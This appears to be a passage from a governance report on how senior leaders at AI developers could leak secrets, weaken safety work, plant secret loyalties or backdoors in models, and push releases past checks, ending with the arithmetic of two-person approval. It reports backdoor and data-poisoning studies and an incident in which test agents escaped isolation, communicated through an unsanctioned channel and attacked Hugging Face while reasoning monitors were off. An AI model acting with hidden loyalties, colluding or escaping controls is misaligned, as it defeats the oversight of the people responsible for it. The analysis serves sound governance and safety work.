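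Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) called for tighter controls on what employees can access. Such controls are a good idea in general but would have helped only partly in this case. Gioino reports that Alfozan already had no access to the room, and that OpenAI had no camera in it when the device was placed there.

About six weeks earlier, he had also allegedly asked one of OpenAI's internal AI agents where important meetings took place and where outside partners usually met. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues had warned that internal AI tools with broad access might reveal information to staff who weren't cleared to see it. Knowing where meetings take place can help someone overhear research secrets.

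The case also shows a weakness in RAND's levels. Level 3 is supposed to stop insiders, but the insights report adds radio monitoring and bans on outside devices in sensitive areas only at level 4. A developer could meet the added measures for level 3 and still have little chance of noticing a small recorder in a boardroom. Developers can start regular searches for hidden devices before adopting the rest of level 4. Anthropic included such searches in its plans in October 2024.

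Executives who have done nothing wrong can still be targets of spying, and so can the people around them. An assistant who books rooms and manages the calendar may know more than most engineers about where secrets are. The risk of spying gives a developer a tactful reason to apply strict controls to its leaders. A founder may welcome a monthly review of his devices to find out whether someone is spying on him, even if he might resent the same review as an attempt to catch him stealing.

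### Do senior people leak less, or get caught less?

Levandowski was senior, but he worked on self-driving cars. The two cases at frontier AI developers, those of Ding and Alfozan, both involve engineers, not executives. Two cases are far too few to show that senior people at these companies rarely leak. In the earlier example of a company with 1,000 staff, of whom 50 are senior, if everyone were equally likely to leak and be caught, the chance that neither of two cases involved a senior person would be about 90% (0.95 squared). The chance would still be 75% if senior people were three times as likely as others to leak and be caught, and 43% if they were ten times as likely.

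Senior people have more to lose, and a founder has little to gain from selling the company's secrets while he still hopes to make a fortune from them. These incentives protect the company less once a leader has fallen out with it or decided to leave, as Levandowski had.

Recorded cases probably undercount harmful disclosures by senior staff. Leaders can often share information with partners and investors legitimately, so a harmful disclosure may look like a business decision. A company may also prefer to settle quietly with a departing executive, because a trial could frighten investors and reveal the secrets the company wants to protect. A famous researcher who joins a rival and uses what she remembers may have broken no law, so there would be no case to record even if the rival gained as much as it would have from stolen files.

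These effects could make senior people look safer than they are, but nobody has measured them at an AI developer. A company could start by reviewing every departure in the same way, whatever the person's rank. Someone outside the leaver's chain of command could check which files the person had opened or copied in the last few months, and which exceptions were still in force. This would show whether departing leaders take more files than departing engineers do, though it wouldn't reveal what a research lead remembers.

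## How could leaders weaken safety work from within?

A leader can also do serious harm without taking anything out of the company. An AI developer's safety processes include testing models for dangerous abilities, monitoring models in use, and controlling what goes into their training and instructions. All of these need staff, computing power and permission, and leaders decide who gets them.

Weakening a safety process takes authority more than privileged access, and it can look like ordinary management. An executive who moves ten people off a safety team may be trying to weaken its work, or may have a better use for them. The record this decision leaves, and who can see it, therefore matter a great deal.

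### What leaders can change, and who would notice

| What the leader does | Record it leaves | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Moves staff or computing power away | Budgets and refused requests | The safety team at once; outsiders only if someone resigns or talks |
| Rewrites a threshold | Old and new versions of the safety framework | Anyone who compares them, if the company publishes both |
| Narrows a test | The test plan and the final report | The testers; outsiders only if the report describes what they left out |
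| Holds back a finding | Drafts, messages and raw results | The people who made the finding |
| Changes a model's instructions | An entry in the code history | Reviewers, and often users within hours |
| Changes a model's training | Training data, code and saved versions of the model | A few engineers, or nobody if the change is small |

Leaders can weaken safety work by cutting a team's resources, without necessarily breaking any rule. If a safety framework requires tests for ten dangerous abilities but the team only has enough people to test five properly, the team will have to skip some tests or do them badly. The framework would still require all ten tests, so reading it would not reveal the shortfall.

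Rewriting a threshold is more visible but can be harder to judge. Suppose a framework requires stronger security once a model can complete half of a set of weapons-related laboratory tasks. A new model completes 55%, and a leader raises the threshold to 60%. She may be right, because the tasks may have been easier than the testers intended. But she also knew that a higher threshold would let the project continue. A developer could reduce suspicion by setting thresholds before testing and publishing the test result alongside any later change.

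Narrowing a test can make the resulting report misleading even if every statement in it is true. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts, testers who make 100 attempts have a 99% chance of seeing at least one success, but testers who make ten have only a 40% chance. A leader who cuts the test to ten attempts to save time will therefore probably get a truthful report that the model never succeeded.

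When a leader holds back a finding, outsiders don't know to ask for it. It helps if an outside reviewer sees unpublished material, as the evaluation group METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report in 2026.

### A change of policy or a breach?

Leaders are usually entitled to change their company's safety framework. Whether they have broken it depends on which rule was in force when they acted, whether they had the authority to change that rule, and whether they followed the procedure for doing so.

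A chief executive who wants staff to start using a new model internally before a required test is finished can do so without breaking a rule if the company's framework is changed first. She could ask the board to remove the requirement, publish the new version once the board agrees, and then let staff start using the model. If she let them start on the same day but had the framework amended afterwards, she would break a rule, although the company would be taking the same risk.

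Anthropic changed its policy when it excluded more insiders from its ASL-3 standard shortly before activating it. People can reasonably criticise the timing, and they are able to because Anthropic published the change.

A change of policy can be more dangerous than a breach because it applies to every later model until someone reverses it, while a breach may affect only one model and leaves the rule in place for the next. The two also need different remedies. Better enforcement might have stopped the second chief executive, who breached the policy. Only a board willing to refuse her, or a rule from outside the company, could have stopped the first from changing it.

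Some conduct falls between changing a policy and clearly breaking it. A leader who keeps a testing rule but never funds the tests hasn't changed the rule, and may be able to deny breaking it if it sets no deadline.

### Who changed Grok's instructions?

The system prompt of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has been changed both with and without the company's approval. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer supplies before a user types anything. Editing it takes much less time and money than retraining the model.

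In February 2025, users found that Grok's prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone, believing it would help. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Babuschkin as saying that Musk "was not involved at any point" and reports his statement that xAI reversed the change once users pointed it out. Babuschkin thought the system had worked as it should, because the prompts were open to inspection. Being able to read the prompts did help users catch the change, but one employee had still been able to alter a live product alone.

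Three months later, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone again altered the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said the change was unauthorised and violated its policies and values. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI investigated the change and reversed it.

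xAI admitted that someone had got around its review process for prompt changes. It promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review, and set up a 24-hour team to respond to bad answers. It didn't name the person or explain how they had avoided review, so outsiders can't tell whether the person was junior or senior.

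When a journalist asked Grok whether the culprit was Musk himself, the chatbot replied that he "wouldn't need to sneak around like some intern". That isn't evidence of what happened inside xAI, but the reasoning is sound. An owner can ask for a different prompt, just as the founder asked for a copy of the model weights, and the people reviewing the prompt work for him.

Musk's influence was more open that summer. In June, after a user complained about Grok's answer on political violence, Musk accused the chatbot of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. In July, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that xAI had told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased.

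The New York Times tested the effect of such changes by asking Grok 41 political questions under each of a series of past prompts. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, Grok declined to say whether the left or right had been more violent since 2016 under the 16 May version. By 6 July, xAI had told Grok to be "politically incorrect", and it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

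FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes a passage showing that by 11 July, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half the questions and to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues. A business version without xAI's instructions gave much more neutral answers, so the instructions probably explain much of the slant. But they didn't give xAI precise control. Shortly after xAI added the "politically incorrect" instruction, Grok praised Hitler, and xAI apologised and withdrew the instruction. By 15 July, xAI had restored an earlier prompt with similar wording.

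Musk says Grok is committed to political neutrality, and he may see these changes as correcting an existing bias. None of these reports claims that the July changes skipped review. If xAI's reviewers approved them, they were company policy, even if they closely followed Musk's own complaints.

Political slant is a much smaller danger than help with making weapons, but an instruction to relax a safety limit could go into the same prompt and get past the same reviewers. Publishing prompts lets the public see such changes even if no one reviewed them. That makes it the most useful of xAI's three promises, though it doesn't reveal changes to the model's training.

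### OpenAI's 20% pledge

Outsiders can't easily see when a team is losing resources. In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team to study how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged to the problem "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means computing power, mainly the specialised chips that train and run models. In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team after the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned.

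*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to 20%. They said its quarterly budgets were far smaller and that senior managers routinely rejected its requests for extra capacity between budgets. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, told the US Senate that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

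Two named people and six anonymous ones make a good case that the team was short of computing power. It is less clear whether OpenAI broke its promise. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn, but Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and wrote that safety work had to keep rising to match the stakes of each new model.

Five US senators then asked OpenAI, in the Office of Senator Brian Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI*, what steps it was taking to honour the pledge or, failing that, what share of its computing power went to safety research. NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* reports that OpenAI said it was keeping the pledge. The company said the pledge had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. It did not say how much computing power that work had received.

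The original announcement partly supports OpenAI's position, because it said many teams would contribute. But it introduced the 20% together with the new team and dedicated it to controlling superintelligent AI, a narrower purpose than safety in general. Counting any safety work toward the pledge, such as filtering abusive messages in ChatGPT, would make it much easier to meet.

The timing was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or very little until the fourth year. To see how much this matters, suppose a company has 1,000 chips in the first year and doubles its stock every year, reaching 8,000 in the fourth.

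| Reading of the pledge | Chips for safety, first year | Chips for safety, fourth year | Share of all chips, fourth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the original chips every year | 200 | 200 | 2.5% |
| 5% of them every year | 50 | 50 | 0.6% |
| 1% for three years, then 17% | 10 | 170 | 2.1% |

On the last reading, a team with ten chips in its first year couldn't say the company had broken its pledge, and nobody could be sure whether it had until mid-2027. On every reading, safety's share of the company's chips would be tiny by then, because the pledge covered only what OpenAI had already secured in July 2023.

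Five of Kahn's sources said the team's shortage of computing power worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and then stopped coming to work, but another said it had existed from the start. The worsening could suggest retaliation, but it also fits the sources' simpler explanation that Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over computing power.

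A safety budget shouldn't depend on one person's standing with the chief executive. To make a pledge of computing power for safety work credible, a developer could state it in chip-hours per quarter, say which work counts, and send usage figures to someone outside management. That person would then see any shortfall within three months, without an employee having to resign to expose it.

### The ByteDance intern

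Companies respond differently when the person accused of interference is a junior employee rather than a leader. In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It later sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million).

ByteDance reportedly said the intern was unhappy with how his team allocated resources and had tampered with code to disrupt its training runs. He reportedly denied this and blamed another intern. The company said the incident hadn't affected its commercial models and that online reports of losses in the tens of millions of dollars were greatly exaggerated.

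If ByteDance's account is right, the intern had to interfere secretly because he had no authority over the resources. An executive with the same complaint could have openly moved the computing power to another project. The research might have suffered just as much, but nobody would have called it sabotage, and there would probably have been no investigation.

### Could a model secretly serve one person?

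Some researchers, including Davidson and colleagues in *AI-enabled coups* (2025), worry that a leader could have a model trained to serve them covertly. People who seize power have always needed many others, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems did enough of these people's work, a small group that controlled the systems would need far fewer people. The systems might be loyal to a leader openly or without their other users' knowledge.

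*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes sophisticated secret loyalties from simpler backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase or situation triggers. For example, a coding model might write secure software for everyone except one government department. A model with a sophisticated secret loyalty would need no trigger, because it would look for ways to advance its master's interests in whatever task it was doing.

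Banerjee and Aarne think executives deserve particular scrutiny because they can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. They cite Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as evidence that concentrated power without accountability is dangerous, but three famous scandals don't show how often executives with similar power behave that way. Banerjee and Aarne rate insider attacks in general as moderately likely and consider states the most likely attackers.

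Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that a company could build up a great deal of power by deploying AI internally, without anyone outside noticing. A model with a secret loyalty might also pass it on to newer models, since developers increasingly train them on text that older models have written.

There is good evidence that people can plant simple backdoors. In an Anthropic experiment published in 2024, researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived later safety training. Banerjee and Aarne also cite a study in which 250 malicious documents were enough to create a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. At their figure of 1,150 tokens (word fragments) per document, that is about 290,000 tokens, so an insider might need to change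 very little of the training data. But that backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, which is much simpler than making them serve someone's interests.

Finding a backdoor is harder than planting one. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced a programme on the problem in 2019. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main detection methods. One looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights, and the other works backwards to find the trigger. Both had some success, but the first became much less effective on large models and the second takes a lot of computing power. Reese and colleagues call detection in large language models unsolved, and say that defenders can't be certain they have fully removed a backdoor even after finding it.

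Marks, Treutlein and colleagues report a more encouraging result in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, and the one without that access failed. At a real developer, the leaders under suspicion may decide how much access the investigators get.

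Banerjee and Aarne point out that a broad bias is much easier to find, because it appears whenever someone asks enough questions on the subject. The New York Times tested Grok in roughly this way. A leader who wanted to stay hidden would need something subtler.

Sceptics can reply that nobody has shown an executive trying this, and that models may not be capable enough. Banerjee and Aarne themselves judged in 2026 that current models lacked the awareness, intelligence and independence to scheme on someone's behalf. But they thought this might soon change, and models are improving quickly.

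Another objection is that the plotter would have to trust the model. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone attempting such a coup would make it easy for AI systems with their own goals to take power, since few people would be left to control them. This risk might deter a cautious leader, but if a reckless one went ahead anyway, it would make the attempt more dangerous for everyone else.

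The need for accomplices may be the biggest practical obstacle. A chief executive who can't train a model needs engineers to do it, and any of them might refuse and tell someone. If each had a 20% chance of doing so, independently of the others, a plan that needed ten engineers would have about an 11% chance of staying secret (0.8 to the power of 10). With two engineers, the chance would be 64%. This protection therefore weakens as AI systems take over more of the training work.

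Stix and colleagues propose rules on who may use internal models and for what, with a board and a technical team to enforce them. Both bodies would be weak checks if the chief executive chose their members. They also suggest giving selected government agencies a description of each advanced system and its safety tests before the company starts using it. Officials whom the chief executive can't dismiss would then know that the model exists, though a written description wouldn't expose a well-hidden loyalty in it.

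## How could a leader push a release past its checks?

At most leading developers, the chief executive or their subordinates decide whether to release a model. A leader who wants to launch early can therefore often overrule a safety objection without breaking any rule or enlisting engineers in secret. The documented disputes are mostly about the steps that come before the decision.

### From test results to a launch

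OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes these steps in unusual detail. In the version of April 2025, they run as follows:

1. Staff run automated tests for dangerous abilities and write up the results.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI staff, judges whether the model has reached a threshold called High or a more serious one called Critical. It can also ask for deeper testing.
3. If the model has reached a threshold, staff describe the planned safeguards in a second report.
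4. The group recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards.
5. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk.
6. A committee of the board can review the decision and demand information, and the board can reverse it.

The chief executive has influence well before step 5. They, or someone they designate, appoint the group's members for one-year terms, choose its chair and fund the work on safeguards. Leaders can also decide without the group, which the framework says "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

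Suppose the group says a model needs another month of work on its safeguards, but the chief executive launches it on schedule because he thinks the remaining risk is small. The framework gives him that power, so this isn't management override. The group has to record its reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendation, so some of his colleagues could learn of the disagreement. But the framework doesn't require him to tell the board that he rejected the advice.

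The board might then hear of the dispute only after the launch. It could still order OpenAI to withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it couldn't recall one whose weights anyone can download. A rule that every rejected recommendation goes to the board before launch would add very little work.

### Who can change the rules?

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the staff member in charge of the policy) jointly decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. The two also propose changes to the policy, which the board must approve after consulting the trust.

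At OpenAI, a proposed change to the framework goes through the same process as a release. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the chief executive decides. The chief executive can therefore decide both whether a model meets the rules and what the rules are, unless the board steps in.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI said less about this in the frameworks they published in 2025.

| Developer and version | Final say on release | Final say on changing the framework |
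|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Chief executive or their designate; the board can reverse | The same |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and trust must also approve in one case | Board, after consulting the trust |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | An internal governance body | Not specified |
| Meta, February 2025 | A group of senior decision-makers | Not specified |
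| xAI, August 2025 | Not specified; names owners for particular risks | Not specified |

Having a group decide gives some protection against one person's bad judgment, though the group's members still work for the company. If a framework doesn't specify who decides, it will be hard to establish afterwards who waived a rule.

OpenAI and Anthropic both plan for pressure from rivals. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It has to announce the change, remain more protective than the rival, and judge that overall risk won't meaningfully increase, but it doesn't need anyone else's agreement. At Anthropic, the board and the trust must approve the risk assessment if an argument about rivals' models plays a major role in the decision.

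Anthropic's rule seems better, because a leader who is losing a race is badly placed to judge how much risk is justified by competition. But the rule depends on whether the argument's role was "major", and the policy leaves questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

### Months of use before any release

Release checks come late in a model's life. Delaney and colleagues report that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch. They also expect developers to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, since rivals could use them too. A rule that applies only at release would never apply to a model that stays inside the company. Even if the company plans a release, several teams may already depend on the model by the time the review begins, which makes it harder to say that the model is unsafe.

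In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, one company said it had completed external safety tests only after broad internal deployment. Another said it had finished external tests for cyber-offence, scheming and situational awareness before such deployment, but not all the others.

Current rules only partly close this gap. OpenAI's framework covers AI agents used only inside the company if they are a substantial advance in capability. But it requires safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level, while models at the High level need safeguards before deployment. Anthropic has to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. Anthropic makes that determination itself, and staff may already be using the model. California and New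 York require developers to explain how they manage the risks of internal use, but Delaney and colleagues point out that neither state sets a minimum standard.

In May 2026, OpenAI also published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties. The framework covers internal models only "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around human oversight. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, the company faces penalties in California if it violates this narrower framework.

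Even a rule that covers internal use may be unclear. In April 2025, the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said that the framework "probably" required safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour for large-scale internal deployment of a model rated High for cybersecurity.

That doubt became important in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had left out those safeguards and so broken California law. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It conceded that the rule's wording was ambiguous, but said it had meant the rule to apply only to models that could also work alone for long periods. That may well be what OpenAI meant, but a company that interprets its own ambiguous rule after a release will rarely conclude that it broke the rule.

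The most serious known incident at OpenAI happened before any decision to release the models involved. In July 2026, the company disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain's account of OpenAI's disclosures, about 1,200 agents had communicated through a channel they weren't supposed to have, and around 700 joined the attack. On 27 June, staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The monitors that read models' reasoning weren't running on those tests.

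The incident is weak evidence about the risk from senior staff, because nobody has shown that an executive made these decisions, but it is much better evidence that a release check can come too late. By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal use of models with access to tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

### Bing's test in India

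In late 2022, Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India that used an early form of GPT-4, which OpenAI hadn't yet released. The two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve such uses first. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft hadn't waited for the board's approval. He also said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch.

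Microsoft at first denied that the test used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, it acknowledged that some of the results came from an early version of GPT-4 and that the safety board hadn't reviewed the test beforehand. Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), says OpenAI's independent directors found out only because an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting.

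Apparently only the joint safety board could properly have waived the rule. Nobody has established publicly who ordered the test or whether that person knew the rule, so it is hard to say whether rank mattered. Haste is a plausible cause, since Microsoft wanted to beat Google to AI-assisted search. But weak oversight explains more, because Microsoft could start the test without the safety board's approval and OpenAI's directors had no regular way of finding out.

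### What Altman said about approvals

Hagey also writes that in the winter of 2022 Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint safety board had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents and found that the safety board had approved only one. In May 2024, after leaving OpenAI's board of directors, Toner said publicly that Altman had given directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes several times.

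Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, described a similar episode. She said Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go to the safety board. In a sworn deposition played at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, she said Altman's claim was untrue and that the company's top lawyer had told her something different.

Altman said in 2024 that he significantly disagreed with Toner's recollection of events. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, cited an outside law firm's review, which concluded that the previous board hadn't dismissed Altman in 2023 over concerns about product safety. Musk's lawsuit was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose, so the trial didn't settle who was right about the approvals.

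Neither episode shows that an unapproved model reached the public, and both could have innocent explanations. An executive handling several launches might confuse features a committee has approved with those it is still considering, and a lawyer's casual remark might sound like a ruling. However, Toner and Murati described different decisions, and Murati gave her account under oath.

If Toner's and Murati's accounts are accurate, the safety board had a rule requiring its approval, and Altman couldn't waive it alone. His rank best explains how he could have got a release past the rule, because people will usually believe a chief executive who says that a check is complete or unnecessary. He may have wanted to release quickly, but neither account depends on that motive. Toner and Murati both discovered that what he said was wrong by checking with the original source. A register of approvals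 that directors and executives could read would make such checking routine.

### GPT-4o's week of testing

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. That July, The Washington Post reported that members of the safety team had felt pressure to finish their tests in about a week, because leaders had already set the launch date. One anonymous source told the paper, "We basically failed at the process." Invitations to the launch party reportedly went out before testing began.

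OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team said the team had completed the tests but was rethinking how it worked.

OpenAI's framework required tests before release but set no minimum time for them, so nobody had to waive a rule to keep the testing short. The leaders who chose the release date created the rush that probably explains the short schedule.

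More time might not have changed the decision. In August 2024, OpenAI published results that rated GPT-4o medium risk for persuasion and low risk in the other categories, and the framework at the time allowed the release of medium-risk models. The greater danger is that a hurried team misses an ability that would have put the model in a higher category. For comparison, Delaney and colleagues say outside evaluators at METR had three weeks with GPT-5 before its release in 2025. A developer could avoid the problem by setting the launch date only after it has the test results.

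### Google and Meta

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 but didn't publish its model card, a summary of the model's abilities and safety tests, until about three weeks later. Google said the first version was experimental and that it had tested the model before making it available. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a transparency pledge it had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google said it was keeping its public commitments.

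The pledge was voluntary and oversight was weak, so Google could decide for itself what counted as a full release. Competition may explain the timing of the release. There is no public evidence that a particular executive overruled anyone.

In a court filing in January 2026, New Mexico's attorney general alleged that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had rejected safety staff's proposals for limits on chatbots that could hold romantic conversations with minors. The filing relied on internal messages from 2024, and according to some of them he had turned down parental controls. Meta accused the state of cherry-picking, and said the documents showed that Zuckerberg wanted to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users.

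If the allegation is right, this is a clear example of a leader using rank to push a release past its checks. The safety staff could advise against the product but apparently had no power to stop it. Zuckerberg also controls most of Meta's shareholder votes, so its directors would have found it hard to overrule him. The dispute was about harm to children rather than the catastrophic risks that safety frameworks cover, but Zuckerberg would have great influence over either kind of decision.

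### Two delays and a pause

Some checks seem to have worked. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the company's safety committee would become an independent board committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Engadget noted that Altman was no longer a member and that the committee could delay launches.

Kolter testified at the Musk trial that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that the committee's requests for more information had caused other delays, and that the committee had met no pushback. This is sworn evidence from someone who doesn't report to the chief executive. But the public still knows little about when or why the committee used its powers, as Not For Private Gain points out.

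OpenAI's executives have also slowed their own work. In August 2026, tests suggested that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help, which would put it at the Critical level. On 6 August, the company concluded that it couldn't rule this out. The next day, it published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which said it was pausing any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls.

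OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, connected the company's concerns about Astra with the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said it had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold. According to Not For Private Gain, that run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and the company released Astra two days later, 27 days after its first warning.

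The pause probably slowed OpenAI in a close race, and it applied to internal work, which release checks often miss. But the framework gave little guidance on what to do next. It didn't specify safeguards for Critical models, because OpenAI expected to update it before building one. Not For Private Gain says OpenAI hadn't updated the framework when it rated Astra Critical, and accuses the company of improvising. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a rewrite was under way in August.

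That month, OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team, which did this work, and gave the team's duties to other groups, according to *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's database of incidents. This did not necessarily weaken the tests, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell who was responsible for them.

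Executives imposed the pause on themselves, and there is no public sign that the chief executive wanted to continue. Kolter's two delays are better evidence of a working check, because the requests came from outside management. But the committee met no pushback, so the delays don't show what would happen if a chief executive refused to wait.

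## Which technical controls still work on the people who run them?

A board committee can ask a chief executive to wait, but some technical controls force him to. In the 1870s, after robbers had begun forcing cashiers to open vaults at night, American banks started fitting time locks, which kept the vault shut until a set hour even for someone who knew the combination. The locks stopped dishonest cashiers as well as robbers, and gave robbers much less reason to threaten honest cashiers.

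Few of the controls that AI developers describe still work on the people who run them. Most depend at some point on one person refusing another, so they weaken when the person asking is their boss. Controls that a machine enforces are stronger, unless the boss can order someone to change the machine's settings.

### Fewer people, for less time

The simplest control is to give fewer people access to the model weights. Suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance per year of stealing the weights or having their login stolen. The chance of at least one incident in a year is then about 39% if 500 people have access and about 5% if 50 do.

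A developer can often reduce the number of people who can copy its model weights without stopping anyone's work. RAND (2024) points out that most uses of the weights don't require read access to the whole file. For example, a researcher testing a model can get its answers through an interface that runs the model but doesn't let her copy it.

Access lists work less well on senior staff because an administrator may hesitate to remove a founder, even though the founder probably needs access less than anyone. A rule that removes everyone who hasn't used their access for a month avoids the awkwardness, since nobody has to single the founder out.

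Time-limited access removes permissions automatically. An engineer who needs the weights for two four-hour sessions a month would have access about 1% of the time, so her login, if stolen, usually wouldn't open the weight store. But a leader's access can become permanent in practice if the person who renews it never asks why the leader still needs it.

Anthropic and OpenAI both report putting time limits on access. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that permission to access weights expires automatically. OpenAI said in a 2024 post about its research infrastructure that permissions for sensitive resources expire unless someone renews them. The post also says that access to stored weights requires approval from more than one person.

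### The arithmetic of a second approver

Under Anthropic's version of two-party authorisation, called "two-party control", an employee who needs access to weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. Anthropic says this makes it less likely that a thief who takes over one account will reach the weights. The control should also stop an engineer from reaching them alone.

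Two-person approval does less to stop a founder, who can ask one subordinate to make a request and expect another to approve it. The figures below are illustrative and assume that an approver lets through 5% of improper requests from a peer and 40% of those from a superior.

| Who must approve | Share of improper requests that pass |
|---|---|
| Two peers, deciding independently | 0.25% |
| One subordinate | 40% |
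| Two subordinates, deciding independently | 16% |
| Three subordinates, deciding independently | 6.4% |
| Two subordinates who answer to the same superior | Between 16% and about 40% |
| One subordinate and one outsider who treats the requester as a peer | 2% |

If two subordinates each have a 40% chance of approving an improper request from the founder, and they decide independently, the chance that both approve it is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, or 16%. But subordinates of the same person are unlikely to decide independently. Suppose both give in whenever the founder calls a request urgent, and he does so for 40% of his improper requests. Both will then approve the same 40%, and the second approver will never stop a request that the first let through.

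In most real cases, the approvers' decisions would overlap only partly. If *p* is the chance that each approves and *r* is the correlation between their decisions, the chance that both approve is:

*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

With *p* at 40% and *r* at 0.5, the result is 28%. With *r* at 1, it is 40%.

An approver's independence therefore matters more than the number of approvers, and adding more subordinates is a poor solution. Even if subordinates decided independently of one another, it would take seven of them to beat two peers. If their decisions were perfectly correlated, a hundred would be no better than one. A single outsider who let through 5% of improper requests would do better than three independent subordinates.

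The calculation also assumes that the founder accepts a refusal. If he could keep asking until two of ten subordinates agreed, and each decided independently, he would succeed about 95% of the time. The approval system should therefore choose the approvers itself, and a refusal should end the request unless someone outside the founder's chain of command reopens it.

The outsider could be a security specialist whom the board appoints, or someone in internal audit who doesn't report to the chief executive. They need enough technical knowledge to understand a request, and they need to be available at short notice. This makes an independent reviewer harder to arrange than a nearby colleague.

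### How often do people defer?

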